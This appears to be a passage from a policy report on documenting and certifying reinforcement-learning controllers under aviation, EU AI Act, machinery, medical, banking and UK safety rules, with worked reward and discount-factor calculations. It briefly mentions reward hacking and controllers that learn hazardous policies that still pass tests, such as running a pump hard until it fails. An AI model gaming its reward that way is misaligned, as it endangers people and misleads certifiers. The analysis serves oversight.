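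A simulator used to train a controller needs closer examination than the software used to train a runway detector. If a faulty library produces a bad detector, tests on independent pictures will probably reveal it, so the safety argument need not rely on the library. But developers often train and test a controller in the same simulator. If that simulator underestimates how quickly the aircraft loses speed in a climb, the controller will learn to climb too steeply and still pass. The certifier should ask for tests in a different simulator or in real flight.

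The limits on errors with new inputs are easy to miscalculate for a controller. Suppose a fixed model fails in a share f of n independent test cases. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, its true failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most

f + √(ln 20/(2n)).

For 1,000 pictures, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points. If a controller makes 1,000 simulated flights of 30 seconds, with 20 steps a second, the margin is also 3.9 points, because the steps within a flight depend on one another and only whole flights count as separate test cases. Counting all 600,000 steps would wrongly reduce the margin to 0.16 points. Even the 3.9-point margin applies only to further flights in the same simulator. Retraining also changes which situations the controller gets into, so the developer has to repeat the test flights, whereas a retrained runway detector can be scored on the same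 pictures.

The missing row can matter as much as the other four because, as with the pump, changing any of these settings can reverse the best policy while the reward function stays the same. At 20 steps a second, γ = 0.99 gives a flight controller a horizon of only five seconds, and a stall 30 seconds ahead keeps about 0.2 per cent of its weight. If the training code stops each flight after 20 seconds and treats that as a real ending, the return never includes the stall. LM-06 is the objective closest to these choices, because running the controller less often on the aircraft than in training would count as a change between training and deployment.

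At least one published process includes a stage that covers the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, a US slide presentation by Senczyszyn (2025), sets out six stages. The second covers the algorithm and the simulation environment, and the third covers the reward and cost functions and the safety requirements. Both come before training, and the last stage compares the trained agents. EASA could add similar stages to the first half of its W-shaped process without changing the second half, which concerns the finished model.

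Until then, a developer might bring a reward-trained policy within the present limits by training a controller with reinforcement learning, recording its actions in millions of situations, and training a second network to imitate them. The second network would have learned offline from labelled data, as EASA requires. A developer could copy the ACAS X lookup table in the same way. The Collins network, which stands in for a conventional algorithm, suggests that such arrangements are realistic.

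The labels would be correct in that they matched the first controller, and the second network's records could be complete without covering the reward, the horizon or the rejected alternatives, because these belong to the first controller, which never flies. When a program produced the labels, a certifier should therefore ask what the program was optimising and require its specification as part of the data documentation.

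## The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

Outside aviation, European law comes closer to requiring a written objective. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems ("providers") to describe in a technical file what the system is designed to optimise for. In July 2026, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this duty and removed machinery from most of the Act. An industrial robot with a learned controller now comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which does not yet contain the same wording.

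### The wording of Annex IV

The European Commission's *Annex IV*, a page on its help site for the Act, gives the official list of what the technical file must contain. Four phrases in point 2(b) relate to the system's objective.

| Wording | An answer that would probably satisfy it | What the answer could omit |
|---|---|---|
| "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" | Why the team chose reinforcement learning and this kind of reward | Weights, rejected rewards |
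| "what the system is designed to optimise for" | "High output without injuries" | Reward formula, discount factor, step length, rules for ending an episode |
| "the relevance of the different parameters" | "Avoiding injuries matters more than output" | The value of each parameter |
| "the decisions about any possible trade-off made" to meet the Act's requirements | Why the team gave up some accuracy for robustness | Trade-offs that affect none of those requirements |

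None of these phrases clearly requires a developer to state the reward formula, the discount factor γ or the rejected rewards, and a paragraph of prose would satisfy all four. The pump's developers could write that they designed the controller to raise flow and avoid failures, and that the penalty for a failure is twice the reward that hard running can earn. Both statements are true of the controller with γ = 0.9, even though it runs the pump hard until it fails.

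A certifier who wants the reward weights and γ can argue best from Article 11, which requires the file to give authorities and notified bodies "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form" to assess compliance. If nobody can tell without γ whether training favoured a hazardous action, then γ is necessary information. I expect a careful certifier to win this argument for a safety-critical controller, although the provider could reply that its test results are enough. The certifier could also argue that "parameters" includes the reward weights and γ, but this argument is weaker because the provider has to explain only their relevance, which it can do without giving a number.

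The case for disclosing rejected rewards is weaker. Point 2(a) covers the "methods and steps performed for the development" of the system. A strict reader could take that to include every reward the team tried, but a provider could equally write only that it tuned the reward in simulation. Point 6 covers changes during the system's lifecycle, but a provider can easily read the lifecycle as starting with the first version on sale.

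Other parts of Annex IV would help a certifier check the objective indirectly. Providers must describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, which should include any reward hacking that the final policy might repeat. They must also explain why their performance metrics suit the system and supply test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. If the reports show a machine running hard while its bearing temperature rises, the certifier has a reason to request the reward function.

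The data rules fit reinforcement learning less well. The Omnibus keeps the quality criteria for training, validation and testing datasets but applies them only "whenever such data sets are used". A provider whose policy learned entirely in a simulator could claim that it used no datasets. It would then most naturally describe the simulator under development methods, although Annex IV does not mention simulators.

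A network trained to imitate another controller would raise the same difficulty here as in aviation, because its developers could truthfully write that it optimises agreement with the first controller. Point 2(a) also requires providers to explain any use of pre-trained systems or tools from third parties. This clearly covers a controller bought from another company, but it is less clear whether it covers one the provider trained itself.

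The Omnibus directs the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies, and notified bodies must accept it. If the form has no field for the reward function, a start-up could complete it without supplying the function. The Act uses very similar wording for general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### Who reads the file

The Act provides two assessment procedures of its own, which are reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In one, called internal control, the provider assesses its own system. In the other, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

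Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and only the biometric systems among them can require a notified body. According to *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, SpringLex's copy of the article, a biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose whether to use a notified body, but must use one if no such standards exist. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law.

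The same list includes safety components for water supply and road traffic, but their providers assess their own compliance. If the pump controller protected a town's water supply, its developers would both write the file and assess it, and no outside certifier would need to see γ before the pump went into use.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the AI documentation duty starts |
|---|---|---|
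| Safety controller for water supply or road traffic | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system | Notified body, or the provider if it has applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Lift, medical device or other product in Section A of Annex I | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Notified body for six categories | Commission rules due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

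For products in Section A, the AI requirements become part of the assessment under the product's own law. Under the Omnibus, adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess as long as it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

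Notified bodies will have to use new codes to specify which types of AI they are applying to assess. One code, AIH 0205, covers "AI systems that learn from their environment". Reinforcement learning seems to belong there, though a provider might argue that a policy no longer learns from its environment after training ends. The classification matters because the code should indicate whether the notified body has staff who can assess a reward function.

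Some systems may never need a file, because a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining a policy on a new reward function ought to count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not mention retraining.

After a sale, national market surveillance authorities may inspect the documentation. Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep the documentation available to these authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. This requirement does not cover a development log that was never part of the documentation, so a company could delete its record of rejected reward functions much sooner.

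Authorities have narrower access to source code. Article 74, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the authority need the code to assess conformity and that checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authority must also give reasons for its request. A provider could still object that the reward function belongs to the training program, not to the source code of the system on sale. A certifier should therefore ask for the reward function as documentation, well before a dispute about code arises.

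### Reward functions as trade secrets

The AI Act does not require providers to publish the technical file, and Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to keep what they obtain confidential. The article expressly protects trade secrets and source code. Developers may regard their reward functions as trade secrets and reasonably object to publishing them. A good set of weights can take months to tune, as it did for ACAS X, and a competitor with the list of rejected rewards could avoid many of the same failures.

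A reward formula may also be less useful to a competitor than developers fear. A reward may work well with only one training set-up, as in Booth and colleagues' grid game, so a competitor would probably need the simulator, algorithm and settings too. But a certifier who wants to repeat the training needs the same material, and a file that contains all of it would be the most damaging to leak.

Notified bodies often work for several companies in the same industry, and a confidentiality clause cannot undo a leak. If the risk of a leak is a serious concern, the developer could let the certifier read the log and calculate returns on the developer's premises. The certifier would take away the results and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would later show whether anyone had changed the file. The Omnibus contains a similar compromise for investigations by the Commission's AI Office, where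 companies may see the case file on negotiated terms that protect business secrets.

Confidentiality makes it harder to check the certifiers. Knox and colleagues could audit driving rewards because the papers describing them were public, but the Act gives outside researchers no right to do the same with a commercial controller. A certificate could still include a few calculated results, such as the accident rate at which working and standing still earn the same expected reward, without disclosing the reward's weights.

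### A learned controller on an industrial robot

Suppose a robot arm takes parts from a conveyor while people work beside it. A policy trained in a simulator sets the arm's speed, slowing the arm when a sensor detects someone nearby. The manufacturer stops all training before it sells the robot.

The controller is an AI system under the Act. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". For the controller to be high-risk as part of a robot, it must also be a safety component, and the robot must require assessment by a third party.

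The controller probably meets the safety condition because part of its purpose is to protect people. If a separate scanner cut the power whenever someone came close, the manufacturer could argue that the policy served only automation or performance, which the Omnibus excludes from the definition of a safety component. But the exclusion does not apply if a failure of the policy would endanger health and safety. A certifier would therefore have to check whether the scanner could prevent an injury even if the policy moved the arm in the worst possible way.

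The Machinery Regulation determines whether the robot needs a third-party assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require one. Most are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, but one covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another, which the legislation tracker Parltrack gives in full, covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind that ensure safety functions.

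The robot would have to come under the category for embedded systems. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, defines a safety component as something that a company sells separately and that the machine does not need in order to function. The arm's controller meets neither condition, because it is built in and the arm cannot move without it.

The regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is uncertain whether the term covers a policy that stopped learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) points out, in a commercial blog post with no legal authority, that most machine-learning systems in use adapt only during training. The ordinary meaning of the words favours excluding such systems, since a fixed policy does not evolve once the robot is in a factory.

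The rule's purpose suggests the opposite. An EU document on revising the older machinery law, available from the Austrian Parliament, raised doubts about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before a sale. Fixing a neural network's weights removes the risk that the network will change later, but doesn't make it easier to understand.

Two manufacturers with the same controller could reasonably disagree about whether its fixed policy counts as self-evolving, and the answer determines how both laws treat the robot. If the policy counts, a notified body must assess the robot, the controller is high-risk under the AI Act, and the robot will have to meet the new AI requirements from 2028. If it does not count, and the robot is not in another listed category, the manufacturer can assess the robot alone. The controller then also falls outside the high-risk category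 for products, so the new requirements will not apply.

### What a robot's file would contain

The Machinery Regulation's annexes, as listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, include one on technical documentation and several on assessment procedures. A notified body can examine a design (type-examination), assess the manufacturer's full quality assurance system, or verify an individual machine. Type-examination gives it the best chance to ask about the reward function. A quality assurance assessment focuses on how the company works, so the certifier may learn that a development log exists without reading the entry on the discount factor γ.

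The Machinery Regulation's documentation annex requires a risk assessment. For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, it also requires, where appropriate, a description of the development, testing and validation processes. As under the AI Act, a manufacturer could write this description in prose. The manufacturer must keep the documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can obtain the safety software's source code or programming logic if they give reasons and need it to check compliance.

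That access may not extend to the reward function. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as "the currently installed version" of the software, written so that people can understand it. Neither the reward function nor the alternatives the designers rejected are normally installed on the robot. The network's weights are installed, but no one can understand them by reading them.

A calculation shows what a certifier would lose. Suppose the file truthfully states that training gave 1 point for each part placed and subtracted 500 for striking a person. At full speed, the arm places a part every four seconds, or 900 an hour. If it slows down near people, it places one every five seconds, or 720 an hour, so full speed earns 180 more points an hour.

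Without discounting, and if work continues after an accident, full speed scores higher as long as it causes less than one extra strike every 2.8 hours (500/180). The penalty would have to be 3.6 million for one extra strike in 20,000 hours, about ten years of single shifts, to offset the gain from full speed. The certifier needs the formula and the two working speeds to calculate this. A short horizon could favor full speed even more if the arm has to slow down several seconds before a possible collision.

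### The dates and the gap before 2028

The Machinery Regulation begins to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. As first adopted, the AI Act would have applied its own requirements directly to high-risk machinery from August 2027. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

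Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this arrangement because it temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent rules on AI. That is true, but the Act's rules won't apply to the products that remain under it until August 2028 either. Machinery will be less strictly regulated than those products only if the Commission's new rules are late or weaker.

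The rules for documentation could be weaker. The Commission has to reflect the relevant requirements for high-risk systems, which include technical documentation. But the Omnibus lets it amend only Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for design and construction. Annex IV covers documentation. A duty to describe what a robot's controller is designed to optimise for would therefore have to appear among the safety requirements, unless the legislators also amend Annex IV.

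### Late standards

Standards could make these general duties much more precise, but they are late. The Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those on risk management, documentation and quality management. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the machinery law. Until they are, machinery manufacturers may use standards for the AI Act once the EU has officially referenced them.

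Until then, manufacturers still have to assess the risks. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advised them in May to work from current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability. That advice gives manufacturers of learned controllers good reason to document the reward and the horizon voluntarily, because a risk assessment that ignored what the controller had been trained to do would be hard to defend after an injury.

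Neither Annex IV nor the Omnibus mentions reward functions, so the people who draft the standards will decide whether to include them. A documentation standard could require all four parts of the problem specification. A risk management standard could require the developer to calculate which accident rates are acceptable under the reward, and a quality management standard could require the developer to keep the rejected rewards for as long as the technical file.

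Harmonised standards also change what a provider has to write. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has applied them can list them; otherwise it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. A standard that omitted the reward function could therefore leave certifiers with less information than if there were no standard.

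## Engineering files that record objectives and rejected options

Drafters of European standards for learned controllers could start from existing formats. Engineers in several older fields already record a design's purpose, the reasons for particular choices and, in some cases, the options they rejected. Medical device makers, aviation software developers, large US banks and UK operators of hazardous plants all keep such files for outside readers. Software teams also keep lighter records that no outsider has to read.

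### The design file for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates how companies design medical devices, partly because of what it learned from recalls. A study cited in FDA slides found that adequate design controls might have prevented 44 per cent of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Congress authorised such controls in 1990, and the first rules took effect in 1997.

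On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own wording with an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, according to *FDA QMSR* (2026) by the testing organisation NSF. Under clause 7.3, the manufacturer first writes down the design inputs, including the performance and safety that the intended use demands. It then produces design outputs, such as drawings and code, and reviews them at planned stages. It verifies that the outputs meet the inputs, validates that the finished device suits its users, and controls every later change. The records go into a design and development file for each type or family of device. This file replaces the older "design history file", according to Maven, a consultancy.

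If a company wanted to sell a version of the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that Festor and colleagues retrained, one design input might read "does not recommend the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is already high". The file would link this input to the hazard behind it, a test plan and the test result. The standard also calls for the reason behind the number of test cases, where appropriate. That reason would have helped a reviewer of the York delivery vehicle, which passed one requirement by two missions in 1,000.

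The 30-point penalty that changed the sepsis policy could appear in the file as a design output, while the smaller penalties that did not work might be left out. When the FDA introduced design controls in 1996, it explained that manufacturers had to document changes made after the review that approved the initial design inputs, but not every change in the earliest stages. A team that approves its inputs before training would therefore have to document much of its reward tuning, but a team that tunes first and reviews later could leave out nearly all of it. A certifier should compare the date of that review with the dates of the training runs.

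FDA investigators read the file during inspections. They stopped using the old inspection technique on the day the new rules took effect, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. They now follow compliance programme 7382.850, described in FDA's FAQ page, *Quality Management System Regulation*. Maven reports that they may now also read internal audit reports, which the old rules exempted. An investigator could therefore find an internal auditor's criticism of the choice of discount factor.

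The design requirements also cover devices made for clinical trials under an investigational exemption, so the file has to exist before the product goes on sale. US law treats a device as adulterated if the manufacturer breaks the quality rules, even if the device works. A missing design file can therefore lead to a warning letter or a halt in sales.

### Aviation requirements that need a reason

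DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a narrower rule that fits reward weights well. Under the standard, engineers trace each software requirement to a requirement of the larger system. A software requirement that has no such parent, or that adds behaviour the parent does not mention, is called a derived requirement. Engineers must record why each derived requirement exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because a choice that looks harmless to a programmer may create a hazard elsewhere in the aircraft.

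ARP4754B, the companion guideline for aircraft and their systems, extends the idea beyond software. If designers decide to give an important function its own power supply, the requirements for that supply are derived requirements, because no earlier requirement included it.

One of DO-178C's examples is how often a periodic monitor runs when the system requirements do not set a rate. An entry for the pump might read: "The monitor reads the bearing temperature every second because an overheating bearing takes at least 20 seconds to suffer damage." A systems engineer could check this reason without reading any code. For a learned controller, the corresponding choice is the length of a time step. Engineers would probably record it anyway, because the controller has to run at some rate on the aircraft.

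Reward weights do not trace to higher-level requirements. A system requirement might limit the risk of collision, but it would not set the penalty for a nuisance alert, which the designers of ACAS X at first chose largely by judgement. If engineers treated each weight as a derived requirement, each would need a reason and a safety review.

As worded, DO-178C governs the software that flies, and a reward function belongs to the process that produced that software. A developer could therefore document every derived requirement in the installed software and never mention the discount factor γ. But the certifier and developer could agree at the start of a project to handle the four parts of the problem specification like derived requirements. The aircraft's safety engineers already review derived requirements, so they would need only some training in how rewards add up over time.

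The authority's specialists, or engineers it delegates the work to, audit these records at several points in a project. Any change to a derived requirement goes through change control and back to the safety engineers. If an entry has no reason, the applicant has not met that part of the standard and normally has to supply the reason or remove the requirement before approval. The rule does not cover rejected options. An engineer who considered reading the temperature every five seconds but chose every second has to justify only the choice of one second.

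### Why an operator did not do more

UK safety law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (current issue October 2025), sums up the test in two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? An operator can answer the second question only by giving its reasons for rejecting particular options.

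For novel or complex risks, ONR expects a full comparison of options, which the industry calls optioneering. The operator documents every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, starting from the safest, and explains its selection criteria. It should choose the safest option that is reasonably practicable and record the decision and its rationale in the study. If the operator rejects every option, it returns to the requirements and starts again. ONR also wants operators to consider whether a quick, simple measure could reduce the risk while they install a fuller one.

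An option fails the test only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Britain's general safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does not define "gross", although its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* confirms that the disproportion must always be gross. ONR cites factors of disproportion that a former head of HSE suggested at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher risks to the public.

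HSE's checklist for cost-benefit analysis contains a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. It has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. With HSE's values for each kind of harm, from the early 2000s, the benefit of eliminating the risk is

10⁻⁵ × 25 × (20 × £1,336,800 + 40 × £207,200 + 100 × £20,500 + 200 × £300),

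or about £9,300. With a disproportion factor of ten, it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000. On this calculation, the operator would have no good cost argument against a £50,000 measure that removed the risk, but it could reject one that cost £500,000.

The result depends on the time span, which the reader can see. If the plant had only five years left, the limit would fall to about £18,600, and the operator could argue against the £50,000 measure too. ONR is wary of such arguments and may accept them only if the end of the plant's life is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. It also typically rejects delays in decommissioning that operators justify only by discounting future costs, and expects operators to protect future generations as well as the present one. The pump's γ of 0.9 had an effect similar to such discounting.

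ONR does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole case. The figures are uncertain, and an operator should not use them to excuse poor engineering or to reject established good practice without offering an equivalent alternative. ONR also disregards whether the operator can afford the measure.

Inspectors sample the evidence in proportion to the hazard. The law requires chemical plant operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats as equivalent to reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Operators must review their assessments periodically and whenever circumstances change. They must also compare older plants with modern standards, and an option they rejected 20 years ago may become reasonably practicable as technology improves.

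No law requires a document with "ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable) in its title, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects written evidence in the safety case that a nuclear site licence requires. If the regulator prosecutes, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes the defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which puts an operator with no record of its options in a weak position. Lawyers could undermine a candid Reward Report by arguing for vague wording, but their argument is weaker under the British rule because leaving out the options also carries a legal risk. A company might still prefer a short list of weak alternatives to an honest list, which is why ONR's advice to start from the safest option is important.

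The gross disproportion test is in dispute. In November 2025, the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation and recommended, among other things, a more proportionate approach to risk. Nail (2025), a lawyer at Burges Salmon, notes that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011, in a case where it was described as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. If operators could reject an option whenever its costs exceeded its benefits, the limit in the chemical plant example would fall from £93,000 to £9,300. They would reject more options, but would still have to list them and give reasons.

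### Bank models before and after April 2026

Banks use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. For 15 years, US supervisors judged how banks managed these models by a letter, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the joint guidance and withdrew the office's earlier text.

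The old guidance would have given a certifier of learned policies a lot of useful information. Banks were to document each model in enough detail for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions, and to review it at least once a year. They also had to compare its forecasts with actual outcomes at intervals that matched the forecast horizon, so the horizon had to be recorded. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version for the banks it supervises, describes comparison with alternative theories and approaches as a fundamental part of sound modelling.

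The new guidance is looser on nearly every point that matters for rejected options.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | An unfamiliar reader can understand the model | "Adequate", with no test by an unfamiliar reader |
| Alternatives | Fundamental part of development | Something that testing may include |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
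| Inventory | Includes recently retired models | Models under development or in use |
| Independence | Developers normally do not validate their own work | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |

The 2026 guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner can no longer criticise a bank solely for lacking a comparison with alternatives. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's earlier version set its general threshold at $1 billion.

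The agencies defend the change as a way to match the work to each bank's size and risks. This has some merit, since reviewing a minor model every year may waste effort. Validators still assess and document key modelling choices, and sound practice still includes critical analysis by experts with enough independence and influence to bring about changes. But the agencies removed the expectation that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand it from its documentation, which is the most valuable part for an outside certifier.

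It is also unclear whether the guidance covers learned policies. It applies to AI models that are neither generative nor "agentic", but it does not define "agentic", and a program trained by reinforcement learning to trade bonds might well qualify. The guidance also defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, whereas a policy produces actions. A bank could therefore argue on either ground that its trading policy is not covered, although it would still need suitable controls.

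### A horizon with its alternatives

Every year, the Federal Reserve runs a stress test that estimates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession, and the results affect how much capital the banks must hold. While the agencies were loosening their expectations of banks, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed in a memo to document its own stress test models more fully. It would publish each model's equations, coefficients and assumptions, along with the reasons for modelling decisions and a discussion of alternatives.

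The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (2025) contains an entry of the kind a certifier of learned policies would want. It concerns the money a bank sets aside for loans that will not be repaid, which accountants call an allowance. The model assumes that the allowance always covers the losses expected over the next four quarters. With Lₜ for the loss in quarter t, the allowance is

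Aₜ = Lₜ₊₁ + Lₜ₊₂ + Lₜ₊₃ + Lₜ₊₄.

Each quarter, the model charges the bank's income for the change in the allowance plus that quarter's loss, Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁ + Lₜ. If expected and actual losses agree, this simplifies to Lₜ₊₄, so each loss is charged four quarters before it happens. The model also spreads the difference between the Federal Reserve's opening allowance and the bank's own over nine quarters. Over those nine quarters, the bank is charged for 13 quarters of losses, minus whatever it had already set aside.

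The table applies this arithmetic to a bank that loses $1 billion every quarter and starts with an allowance of $2 billion.

| Look-ahead | Quarters of losses counted | Total charge over nine quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 11 | $9 billion |
| 4 quarters | 13 | $11 billion |
| 8 quarters | 17 | $15 billion |

The Federal Reserve records why it rejected other look-ahead periods. A longer period would need loss projections beyond the 13th quarter, where the Fed's loss models stop, and would make those models more complex. A shorter period would be too lenient, given the Fed's principle of conservatism and a 12-month benchmark in supervisory guidance from 2006.

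An outsider can assess these reasons. The objection to a longer look-ahead is about convenience, like choosing γ because training runs smoothly. The benchmark comes from guidance for an older accounting method, but according to the same document, all the tested banks now use a method that covers losses over a loan's whole life. The Federal Reserve describes the newer method as an alternative and is still considering it. The entry does not estimate how a different look-ahead would change a bank's capital, but a reader can make a rough estimate from the formulas.

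Another entry explains why the model keeps each bank's balance sheet at a constant size. The Federal Reserve had previously projected growth, and it considered returning to that approach or assuming that assets shrink. It kept the constant size partly so that banks could not assume they would "shrink to health" by cutting their lending in a recession. The entry also includes an opposing argument from commenters, who thought a growing balance sheet better reflected how banks had behaved under stress.

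A third entry is weaker. For some loans, the model multiplies losses by 1.15 when it calculates the allowance. The Federal Reserve explains that it took the largest value from a range based on data from the 2008 financial crisis, but the entry does not give the rest of the range, so a reader cannot tell how much lower the other values were.

The document ends its entries with questions to the public, such as which other approaches would stop banks from restoring their capital ratios by reducing their assets. The Federal Reserve (2026) planned to run that year's test mostly on the 2025 models while it reviewed the answers. In a statement of 4 February, the Federal Reserve (2026) also kept the existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that take the comments into account. A public body can publish its models more easily than a company can, but a developer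 of learned controllers could write the same kind of entries for a certifier to read in confidence.

### Decision records and whether engineers keep them

Software teams often use a much shorter format, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised it in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. Each record covers one decision on a page or two, under the headings title, context, decision, status and consequences. The team stores the records next to the code. If the team changes a decision, it writes a new record and keeps the old one, marked as superseded.

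A record for the pump could be titled "Raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99". The context would be the pump failure at minute 30, and the consequences might include slower training. Nygard's headings do not include rejected options, though some later templates add them. Version-control software dates each entry and shows who wrote it, so a reason added a year later is easy to spot unless someone rewrote the project's history.

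Researchers had proposed more elaborate tools decades earlier. In Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel's IBIS method, from 1970, designers record each issue, the possible positions on it and the arguments for and against each position, so the record includes the rejected positions. For the pump, the issue would be how far ahead the controller should look, and each candidate value of γ would be a position. Designers must classify their thoughts as they work, and the person who benefits is often someone else, years later.

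The evidence on whether engineers keep such records is modest. *A survey of architecture design rationale* (Tang, Babar and colleagues, 2006) received 81 valid responses from practitioners. Most respondents valued recorded reasons and used them when making design choices, but also reported barriers to documenting them. For *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher and colleagues (2023) searched public projects on GitHub. Few projects used decision records, though the number was growing each year. About half of those that did had only one to five records, so many teams had apparently tried the format without adopting it.

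Public projects may differ from companies that build safety-critical products, and a count of files does not measure the quality of the reasons in them. Still, a certifier should not expect a useful log just because the developer installed a template. The established practices have deadlines and inspectors, which give people a reason to finish the entries.

### Records that someone tidied afterwards

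David Parnas and Paul Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process* (1986) that nobody designs software by moving in an orderly way from requirements to finished code. Customers rarely know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts only after they have started, and people make mistakes. A document that presents a design as a series of well-founded steps therefore describes a process that did not happen.

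Parnas and Clements nevertheless recommended writing that document, because a newcomer needs to understand the finished design and an account of every wrong turn would make this harder. They compared designers to mathematicians, who publish a polished proof instead of the first one they found. They also advised designers to record the options they had considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that a later maintainer would not have to rediscover them.

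A file that records objectives and rejected options serves maintainers well but certifiers only partly. Both want to know whether a discount factor of γ = 0.99 is a good choice, but a certifier also wants to know whether the team picked it before or after seeing the test results, and how many other values it tried. Suppose a team tried 40 reward functions and one passed the safety test by luck. A file that listed only three sensible alternatives would make that result look much stronger than it is.

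Developers can avoid this problem by keeping both the complete log that training software can save, as in the BIRD study, and a short explanation in which engineers cite particular runs. The certifier reads the explanation and checks a few of its claims against the raw log. For example, if the engineers write that they dropped γ = 0.99 because of instability, the log should contain the failed runs.

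### The missing field for the horizon

The table compares what each practice requires or recommends.

| Practice | Objective | Time span | Rejected options | Reasons | Outside reader | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical design file | Intended use, performance and safety | Only if a design input sets one | Not required | For some choices | FDA investigators | At each controlled change |
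| Derived requirements | Behaviour of the software | Rates and time limits in the software | Not required | Required | Aviation authority | When a requirement changes |
| UK option study | Lowest reasonably practicable risk | Life of the plant | Required | Required | ONR or HSE inspectors | Periodically and when circumstances change |
| Bank models, 2011 | Purpose of the model | Forecast horizon, through back-testing | Comparison expected | Expected | Bank supervisors | At least yearly review |
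| Bank models, 2026 | Purpose of the model | No specific entry | Comparison optional | Key choices documented | Bank supervisors | Depends on the model |
| Federal Reserve's stress test | Purpose of each model | Stated, with alternatives | Discussed | Given | The public | When it proposes model changes |
| Decision records | Context of one decision | Optional | Optional | Usual | None | A new record replaces the old |

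The UK option study comes closest to what a certifier of learned policies needs, because it is the only one of these practices in which regulated companies are expected to list the options they rejected and justify each rejection. It also gives them a legal incentive to keep the list. For the pump, the developers would start with the safest option, perhaps a fixed temperature rule, and would have to show that it was not reasonably practicable before relying on a learned policy alone. They would then compare candidate rewards and discount factors by the risk each produced.

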